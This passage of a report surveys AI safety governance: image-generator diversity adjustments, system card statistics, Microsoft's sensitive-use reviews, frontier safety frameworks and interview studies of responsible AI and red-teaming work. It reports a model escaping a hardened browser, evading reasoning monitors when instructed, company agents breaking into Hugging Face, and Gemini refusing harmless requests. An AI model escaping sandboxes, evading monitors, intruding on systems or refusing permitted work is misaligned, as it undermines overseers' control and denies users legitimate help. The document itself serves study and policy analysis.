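Some safeguards address failures that involve no attacker. In July 2022 OpenAI began adjusting DALL·E 2's results when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. It did this to reduce representational harm, since the model would otherwise keep repeating the stereotypes in its training data. After the change, users in OpenAI's internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company did not explain exactly how the adjustment worked.

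Google had a similar aim for its chatbot Gemini. In February 2024, Gemini drew criticism for historically false pictures, including some of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, publicly said the problem arose partly because the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range made no sense. The other cause he gave was that the model had become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

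The soldier example shows why such a rule is difficult to write. Neither "a German soldier in 1943" nor "firefighter" specifies a race, so a rule that corrects prompts only because that information is missing would treat both the same way. A test that counts how often people see diversity would score both results as successes. The content checks would also miss the error, because a historically inaccurate image of a soldier need not be hateful, violent or sexual. Finding the error requires testers who make the requests an ordinary user would make. Microsoft's method includes such testers, although the word "attack" does not suggest them.

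OpenAI's documents on DALL·E 2 discussed at length who appears in generated pictures. The Images 2.5 card breaks its safety results down by categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and extremism, while the Images 2.0 card gives only overall figures for each mode. Neither reports a test of how often the model depicts a chief executive as a woman. The GPT-Live card likewise reports no comparison of accents like the one for GPT-4o. OpenAI may still run both tests, but if so, it has stopped publishing the results where customers would look for them.

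### What a published figure can establish

The numbers in system cards depend heavily on how the company tests. In the Images 2.0 card, 0.9% of adversarial attempts in instant mode got a violating picture past the checks. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI used Images 2.0 as a baseline and reported 1.64% for it. That is nearly twice the earlier figure for what OpenAI presents as the same product, probably because the prompts, the grading or the version had changed. OpenAI also notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown between the 2.5 models and this baseline is statistically significant. Comparing headline figures from separate cards could easily lead a reader to infer progress or decline that did not happen.

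Text and image figures are not comparable either. OpenAI runs many of Astra's safety tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect users, while the image tests cover the complete system. OpenAI selects difficult cases for both kinds of test and warns that the results do not show how often failures occur in normal use. It also revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after release because it had configured the tests incorrectly.

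Most of the figures on safeguards come from developers testing their own products with prompts that outsiders cannot see. Outside testers contribute some results, such as the security company Gray Swan's on Astra's resistance to hidden instructions. Sidhpurwala and colleagues add that without a common format, customers cannot readily compare different companies' products. The descriptions also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists cards for Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1.

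System cards are useful for learning what a company says it has built and which harms it chose to report, but they are weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. For example, OpenAI's documents describe a check that compares an uploaded photograph with the user's instruction. Only tests on the live product can show how often that check stops a picture of a politician in handcuffs.

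## Developers' documents: who decides whether a model is released

A company publishes a system card after someone there has approved the release. Its release review rules set out who decides whether and on what conditions a product is released, and what would make that person refuse. Microsoft has had such rules since 2019, so its documents cover the years before and after generative products arrived. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote a different kind of policy for models powerful enough to help cause a disaster.

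### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the first version of the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, dates from 2019. Microsoft revised it in 2022 to reflect research and its experience applying the rules. The Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on the systems that could affect people most.

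A proposal needs a "Sensitive Use" review if foreseeable use or misuse meets one of three criteria. The first is a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as when a system decides who gets health care first. The second is significant physical or psychological injury, which a faulty safety alarm in a factory could cause. The third is a restriction of human rights, such as when cameras in a public square discourage people from assembling. The criteria aren't specific to any technology, so reviewers can apply them to a lending model or a chatbot.

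Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 of them, about a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Of those, about 21% (roughly 28 cases) were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% (roughly 13) were in financial services. Microsoft gives this breakdown only for custom systems, and a finance case need not involve decisions about people, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether the company reviews more or fewer lending tools than it used to.

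Senior executives oversee Microsoft's responsible AI programme. The Responsible AI Council meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The council's members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. "Responsible AI champions" in the product groups help with daily work, and a board committee follows progress.

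### What Microsoft added for generative products

In 2023 Microsoft wrote requirements for generative AI, based on the existing Standard. The same year, it told the UK government that it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review frontier models before release, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

Microsoft now puts generative products through a separate check before release. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and an automated system selects the requirements that match its risk. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, more than five times the number of sensitive-use cases. It did not publish a count of refusals with these figures, so they don't measure how strict the reviews are.

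More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard in the past year. Core requirements now apply to every model, platform and application, with further requirements for particular situations. One of these, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers open-ended conversation with products that remember the user, which a lending model does not involve. Teams must prevent the product from behaving too much like a person and set boundaries against emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

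Three of Microsoft's case studies show what the reviews cover:

- **MAI-Image-1.** The developers of this image generator named violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. They found that it might draw children when nobody had asked for any, for instance in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block more harmless pictures.
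- **Copilot Health.** A sensitive-use review identified two risks: answers without credible sources, and answers given before the user had supplied enough detail. A user who mentions calf pain may leave out a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. Microsoft had the product ask follow-up questions, used more than 250 clinicians in testing, and first released it to selected American adults.
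- **Copilot Cowork.** This agent sends emails and arranges meetings, and its ability to act triggered a sensitive-use review. It must get permission before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given it. It also refuses to assess individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.

Cowork addresses the older concern with decisions about people by refusing to make them, with no reported comparison of results between groups. The image case study does not list stereotyping among the main risks. Microsoft did add tests for "fair representation of people" to its internal benchmarks, but the case study gives no results from them.

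Microsoft has also begun to write rules for how its models should behave. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft from September that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. If it does, reviewers will have a written standard of conduct to test a model against, as well as a list of uses to examine.

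### OpenAI's framework, step by step

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets thresholds for severe risk and the safeguards required at each one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counts 12 companies with such policies. All 12 policies cover accountability and how the policy will be updated, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

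OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its three main risk categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must have a plausible cause and be measurable. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

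Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

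OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and decides in advance which scores would count as a warning. It tests a version that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get past the refusals, and gives it the best available tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since better methods may later draw more out of the same model. Experts can investigate further when the results leave doubt.

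GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that it scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

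The required safeguards depend on the threshold. Before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity outside the company, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse. Before using such a model widely inside the company, OpenAI must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development. The 2025 framework did not specify these safeguards, but required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

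OpenAI staff then put the test results in one report and the safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision on release. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

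On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had separately paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in an incident that did not involve Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

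The framework and the Hugging Face incident apparently led to delays, tighter security and narrower access. But the written rule called for a halt, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether that broke the rule depends on when OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards, and its August and September announcements give no date. OpenAI also accepted a known weakness when it released Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

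### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well below the danger thresholds or already had the required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its competitors did.

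The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, it separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For this threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include classifiers, access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Under the broader industry recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that its model does not make catastrophe caused by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation for this threshold but does not guarantee it.

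A threshold for automated AI research is harder to define. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. An observed or expected doubling of the rate of AI progress also counts if automation plausibly explains much of it and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

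Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, approve a risk report every three to six months and make the resulting decisions about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Outside review is required when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk.

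Two further revisions in 2026 changed who can check these reports. In April, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the complete report to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. The others get a version with minimal redactions.

At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before a broad release, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The company's main thresholds are its "Critical Capability Levels". In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of these levels and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, added lower "Tracked Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the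 update, explains that these trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups or other non-state attackers.

Microsoft added a capability framework to its older programme in February 2025. The current version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), starts with general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft assesses it in more depth and rates it low, medium, high or critical for specific dangers. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, may approve the model only if safeguards bring the rating down to low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

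### Harms the frameworks leave to other policies

None of the risk categories in the OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft frameworks covers sexual images of real people, cloned voices, invented facts or stereotyped pictures. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a threshold too high to include such cases. The $25 million video-call fraud against Arup, for example, would have to happen 8,000 times to cause $200 billion in damage. A forged nude can do lasting harm to one person and still fall far below the threshold.

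These companies have other rules for such harms. Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects. Microsoft leaves risks that depend on culture and context to its broader programme, and expects customers who build on a model to do some of the work on bias and discrimination. OpenAI emphasises that its other safeguards deal with many harms below the severe threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework. The first version had included a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act. OpenAI argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions had to come from society. It continued to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, accepts that society must do part of the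 work but denies that this excuses OpenAI.

New laws have since brought harmful manipulation back into developers' documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet rules in California and the European Union. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Microsoft added the same risk to its own framework in February 2026, after the EU completed its code of practice and California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. Microsoft has committed to studying the risk but has not yet set a threshold at which it would withhold a model.

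Much of the remaining work falls to trust-and-safety teams, which write and enforce rules against abuse of a service and investigate violations. They mostly act after release. In 2025, for example, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit helped police break up a fraud network that used AI to target older people. But their work can also affect the release decision. Under OpenAI's framework, one way to justify releasing a model rated High is to show that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do too much harm. The evidence can include how quickly human investigators respond and how many accounts testers can open without being detected. A company that relies on this argument has a reason to keep its enforcement team well staffed after launch.

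### Reviewing the use or the model

Microsoft's sensitive-use reviewers ask whether a particular use is acceptable. Under the frontier frameworks, reviewers ask whether a general model is too capable to release without more protection. Applying Microsoft's criteria and OpenAI's thresholds to four hypothetical releases gives very different results:

| Proposed release | Microsoft's sensitive-use review | OpenAI's severe-harm framework |
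|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks patients for treatment | Required, since it affects life opportunities | Requires nothing extra |
| App that makes nude pictures from photographs | Required, since psychological injury is foreseeable | Requires nothing extra |
| Voice-cloning service | Required if serious injury or loss of rights is foreseeable | Requires nothing extra |
| General model that can attack well-defended systems unaided | Depends on the product and its foreseeable misuse | Requires safeguards during development and before release |

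Reviewing how a system will be used works best when reviewers can describe the use. The reviewers of Copilot Health knew that patients would use it, so they could ask what happens when a patient leaves out a symptom. The developer of a general model cannot list everything that millions of customers will do with it, but can test its capabilities without such a list. Capability tests also allow the developer to restrict a dangerous model before anyone proposes a dangerous use.

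However, the capability test gives developers no reason to prevent harms that an ordinary model can cause. Suppose a bank builds a loan screener on a general model that has passed every severe-risk test. Those tests do not measure whether the screener treats applicants fairly. Microsoft's sensitive-use criteria apply if Microsoft builds the screener for the bank. If the bank builds it alone, Microsoft's documents advise the bank to check for bias, and the result depends on whether it does.

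Microsoft added the new reviews to its existing ones, and the number of sensitive-use cases has not fallen sharply. This is evidence that the new reviews have not replaced the old ones, although the number of cases does not show how much time reviewers spend on each. A company with only a frontier framework would have no comparable procedure for software that ranks patients.

### Government access before release

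Governments now test some models too. Microsoft has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, under which experts try to misuse its models or bypass their safeguards. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies to test Astra. Both companies describe the testing as a source of evidence and still decide themselves whether to release a model.

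The US government has gone further than testing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes its actions as licensing in practice. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft frameworks name company executives as the decision-makers, so they no longer fully describe who can stop a release in the United States.

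### Companies that write their own thresholds

The main criticism of these frameworks is that the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 version clearer than the first, but considers it a weak commitment because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

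OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its protection stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's standard depends partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

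Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy raises the same problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, describes forcing companies to work urgently on safeguards as one of their original goals. A company that could not train a stronger model without a certain protection would have a strong reason to build that protection, but it would have less reason if it could change the rule when it fell behind.

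Anthropic replies that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also argues that fixed lists of safeguards have proved too rigid. Microsoft similarly defends its descriptive thresholds as suited to a young science.

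Anthropic has revised its automated-research threshold twice since February 2026, and concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company should correct a definition it finds to be flawed, but if it does so as its own models approach the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change is a correction or merely convenient.

In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. GovAI welcomes the new risk reports but says they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

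## Interviews and surveys: how the work changed inside companies

Employees can describe how a company's release rules work in practice, including what happens when the people who can approve a model are in a hurry, or when a product manager disagrees with a tester. Researchers have collected such accounts since 2019, at first mostly from people who built models that classify or score, and later also from people working on generative models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of this kind published between 2019 and August 2025.

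### Who answered and who asked

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys and 26 ran workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them questions, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the evidence is therefore what employees chose to tell researchers. They may describe the official procedure instead of the usual one, and people who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care more about it than their colleagues do.

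Most participants worked in Western countries, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues give two conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% and 38%, but Americans are the largest group either way. Location affects the answers. European staff often first encountered the subject through the EU's privacy law. A 2023 comparison found that American technology workers worried about data systems reinforcing racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers expected the same systems to narrow income gaps between regions.

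Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's tools are among those they discuss. All nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, and three co-wrote a 2019 study that later researchers used as a baseline. These ties are a reason for some caution about the successes the review credits to companies, although it also reports serious complaints about employers.

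The research also lags behind the industry. Of the 161 studies, 107 appeared in 2023 or later, yet most of the 161 concern predictive models. Interviews can take two years to be published, so a study dated 2025 may describe a company as it was in 2023.

### Earlier and later studies

Deng and colleagues compared the earlier studies with those from about 2023 onwards and found that the work had become more organised:

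| | Earlier studies | Later studies |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers had not thought of fairness or explanation as relevant to their work | Staff outside specialist jobs could explain why the work matters |
| Roles | Individual advocates acted on their own initiative | Companies employed engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts for it |
| Fairness testing | Absent, improvised or prompted by a public incident | In-house procedures, sometimes starting when a team first defines the problem |
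| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | More standardised, and for some staff part of their performance targets |

The change in fairness testing is especially clear. In one earlier study, companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. In another, developers found bias by chance. In later studies, fairness specialists described dedicated testing pipelines, and some developers made testing a habit, especially where their employers supported them in learning the toolkits.

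Fairness testing thus seems to have become more regular as generative products spread. If companies had dropped it as soon as chatbots arrived, the studies from 2023 onwards should have found less of it. But the comparison is loose, because the later studies mostly questioned different people at different companies. Researchers studying fairness testing also look for people who do it, so they miss teams that have stopped.

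Greater awareness did not always bring greater skill. The review distinguishes awareness, which means recognising that an issue exists and matters, from the knowledge needed to deal with it. Some participants in a 2022 study tried to remove bias by deleting the column recording a person's sex, although other columns can reveal the same information. A 2023 study found that some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. For example, a lender whose model fails demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds could cite only equalized odds as evidence of fairness.

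### Asking again after several years

Two of the reviewed studies compare answers over time. Vaast (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, regardless of their level of experience in the field.

Vaast questioned the same people twice, so a change in the sample cannot explain the result, though a change in their jobs might. Some of them had probably become more senior in the three years between rounds, and could have attended meetings in 2023 that they would not have been invited to in 2020. The second round took place soon after ChatGPT's release, while European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, so the study cannot separate the influence of generative AI from that of expected regulation. The review also lists Vaast's study among those in which practitioners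 feared that the work was turning into box-ticking.

Oldfield and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2024 and compared the answers with those from the 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues. A larger share of respondents in 2024 considered fairness important when building models. Oldfield and colleagues interpreted this as "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness", but acknowledged that the two studies differed in design and sample.

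A sampling difference like this can create an apparent trend by itself. Suppose that in both years 90% of fairness specialists and 40% of other engineers call fairness important. If specialists make up 20% of the first sample and 60% of the second, the overall figure rises from 50% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%) to 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. The 2024 result is therefore weaker evidence of change than Vaast's interviews, even though a survey can reach many more people.

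Surveys that ask people to rank several principles give a less encouraging picture of fairness. The review found four such surveys, and privacy came first in all of them, probably because of privacy law. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in the surveys from 2022 and 2023, but below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility in those from 2024 and 2025. Deng and colleagues think this drop is more likely to come from differences in samples and settings than from newer concerns pushing fairness down the list, and there are only four surveys to compare. The rankings are also compatible with Oldfield's result, since practitioners can care more about fairness than before while their concern about reliability grows faster.

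### More staff, but still a low priority

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI less priority than building and releasing products. This complaint appears in both the earliest studies and those from 2025. More than 120 papers report that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, lack the necessary expertise. At least 81 papers must therefore report both problems.

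The studies describe similar problems. Product teams set deadlines that leave time for only a superficial check for bias. Managers assign engineers to the main model before they assign any to testing it, and teams lack designers and policy staff. People work beyond their official roles to fill the gaps, and some burn out. Small companies have more trouble than large ones because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team.

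These counts are of papers, not companies, and a paper can include the complaint based on a few interviews. Deng and colleagues do not break the figure down by year, so it cannot show whether the problem has become less common. The figure is consistent with the growth in specialist roles. If a responsible AI team grows from two people to ten while the product staff it advises grows from 100 to 1,000, the company has five times as many specialists but half as many per product employee.

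Generative AI has worsened the shortage of expertise. Practitioners in several studies struggled to say what a "fair output" from a generative model would be. Designers and policy staff found generative systems harder to understand than the classifiers they had worked with before. Some designers could not explain a product's behaviour to users because they did not understand the general-purpose model it was built on. Teams building chatbots wanted ways to test a whole conversation for invented facts, emotional manipulation or an unsuitable tone, but the standard fairness toolkits offered almost none.

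Generative AI also divides the work between companies. The developer of a foundation model, a large model trained for general use, may never see data from the users of a product built on it. The company that built the product has that data but may know little about how the developer designed the model. A bank that wants to check its chatbot for bias may need information from both. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see who did what.

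Deng and colleagues warn that findings about predictive models may not apply to companies developing foundation models. They call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where speed and high stakes may create different problems.

### Measuring a harm and getting it fixed

Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners in late 2019, before generative products arrived. The practitioners most often complained of a lack of accountability, incentives that worked against them, and poorly informed decisions to sacrifice other goals for performance. They wanted companies to count effects on society among their results. The researchers presented early findings at a workshop, which recommended that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a product.

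By 2023, some companies had adopted formal procedures but had not given ethics staff a veto. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 professionals who worked on AI ethics, or had done so in the previous three years, at eight US technology companies. Five of the companies mainly served businesses and three ran social media. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, when product teams were rushing to add generative features.

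At the companies with more established programmes, product teams had to pass several checkpoints before release. They submitted risk assessments and test results to named reviewers, and at least one company combined this step with its privacy and security reviews. Ethics staff had also built measures of fairness and toxicity into the software that engineers use to compare two versions of a product. Engineers could then see a change's effects on fairness and on the business side by side, without asking the ethics team.

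The participants had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measuring a problem does not disrupt a product team's plans, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. One company brought in an applied scientist's team three months before a major launch and told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so anyone reading its documents would have expected the findings to matter.

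Some product teams also made measurement difficult. One did not give the ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers would use, so the staff wrote software to collect its answers from outside. Other teams kept their release dates secret. Many participants lacked data on users' race or gender, which academic fairness methods usually assume is available, and some used language, region or postcode instead.

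Ethics staff could persuade a product team by arguing that the law required a change, that it would improve the product or that it would help end a public crisis. The legal argument worked best. According to one participant, a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any executive's objection. During a crisis, companies gave ethics staff unusual freedom to change a product, and some staff used that freedom to start longer projects.

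These arguments work better for some harms than for others. A chatbot that invents facts or insults customers is a worse product, so staff could present work on hallucination and toxicity as quality control. Work on fairness towards a small group was harder to justify because few users would notice the improvement. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to do such work if the problem posed no legal risk in the near future and fixing it made the product perform much worse. Companies could therefore give the new harms more attention than the old ones without anyone deciding to abandon fairness.

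The law also shifted attention among older concerns. Some participants said that compliance had taken over their teams' goals, leaving too little time for work on explanation and user control. Regulation, rather than generative AI, displaced this work. Other companies responded to legal pressure by funding entire teams to document models or work on fairness in advertising.

The study includes a few disputes over generative products. In one, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and outputs, but the product team saw this function as a selling point and kept it, accepting stricter limits elsewhere. In another case, a company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke some of its other systems. Participants at different companies also said their employers had known before release about problems that later dominated the news.

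Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed the ethics staff but not the product managers who overruled them. A manager might reply that a restriction would have deprived users of something valuable to prevent an unlikely harm. Many participants partly accepted this argument. They saw their job as supplying information and did not think they knew enough about the product to make the final decision. Several also worried about layoffs, which would make people hesitate to block a launch.

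### Watching the meetings

Direct observation can check what people say in interviews. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of governance and project meetings at one technology organisation between April and November 2023, and interviewed some of the people involved. The organisation's governance team had written templates, workflows and training materials.

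In the project meetings, responsible AI came up once, in passing. A data scientist filling in a design template completed only the part that helped with her current task and skipped the parts on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Counting completed templates would therefore have made the programme look more effective than it was. The organisation did not allow recordings, and a single organisation cannot represent the industry, but the result supports complaints of box-ticking from interviewees elsewhere.

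Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners to test a way to engage such staff. A language model wrote short stories about severe and surprising harms that the participants' own systems might cause. In one story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that few people use the accessible lift and postpones its repairs, leaving a disabled employee trapped for hours. Practitioners who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment measured attention during a study session, so it does not show that anyone later changed a product.

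### Red teams and the companies around them

Developers' published accounts of red teaming focus on methods and findings. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) instead asked 17 people in China how their organisations treated the testing of generative models. Most worked for technology companies, but five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

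Of the 15 people in the main part of the study, 12 tested text models, eight tested image models, two tested video and two tested audio, with some testing more than one medium. The sample is too small to show how the industry divides its effort, but it suggests that testing of voice and video had not caught up with testing of text. The other two participants, whom the researchers interviewed first to try out their questions, both tested for racial and religious bias, so in their company, at least, an older fairness concern had become part of red teaming.

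Ren, Cheon and Li name three organisational obstacles, one of which they call "organizational resistance". Eleven participants said that testing began only after the software existed, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when any serious finding would be expensive to fix. One team testing an AI system for weather prediction paused the sensors connected to it and made it produce false disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might be useful for publicity, then angrily ordered the team to stop because they wanted the engineers defending the system to win. Another tester's boss hinted that letting the defenders win would avoid trouble later.

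Another obstacle is inertia, meaning that testers find little because of how they work. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for weaknesses those colleagues have already considered. One manager assumed that engineers would have protected the model against any attack already documented online and told testers not to try those attacks, so the tests could not check that assumption.

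The remaining obstacle, which the researchers call "mediocracy", is that companies do only enough to satisfy a regulator. One outside expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored AI-written comments for a different set of keywords, so harms that involved none of those words were outside their task. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry so that the regulator would target another company.

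Testers also had little standing. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and in another organisation the whole testing team was four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who looked at disturbing content. In one team that checked AI-generated pornography, men who found the work upsetting left or moved to other tasks, and managers gradually assigned the work to women.

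Political censorship and Chinese regulation shaped some of these cases, so they may not resemble conditions in the United States or Europe. But late testing and pressure from product schedules also appear in the American interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues. A better method would not solve these problems by itself. Microsoft's testers, for example, start by asking what harm a product could do to its users, but when Ren and colleagues asked their participants whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent.

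### Where trust and safety meets responsible AI

Generative AI also brought responsible AI staff closer to trust-and-safety teams. Responsible AI staff mostly work on a model while the company is building it, whereas trust-and-safety teams traditionally started after release. Their work now overlaps because a request typed into an image generator can be both abuse and a test of the model's training.

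*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five six-hour workshops with 43 experts from companies, civil society and universities. The workshops ran between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Four of the five authors work at Google, and the workshops took place in its offices. Participants came from 15 countries, a wider range than in most of the studies of responsible AI staff.

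In all five fields, participants thought that generative AI helped both attackers and defenders. Its effect on existing defences varied:

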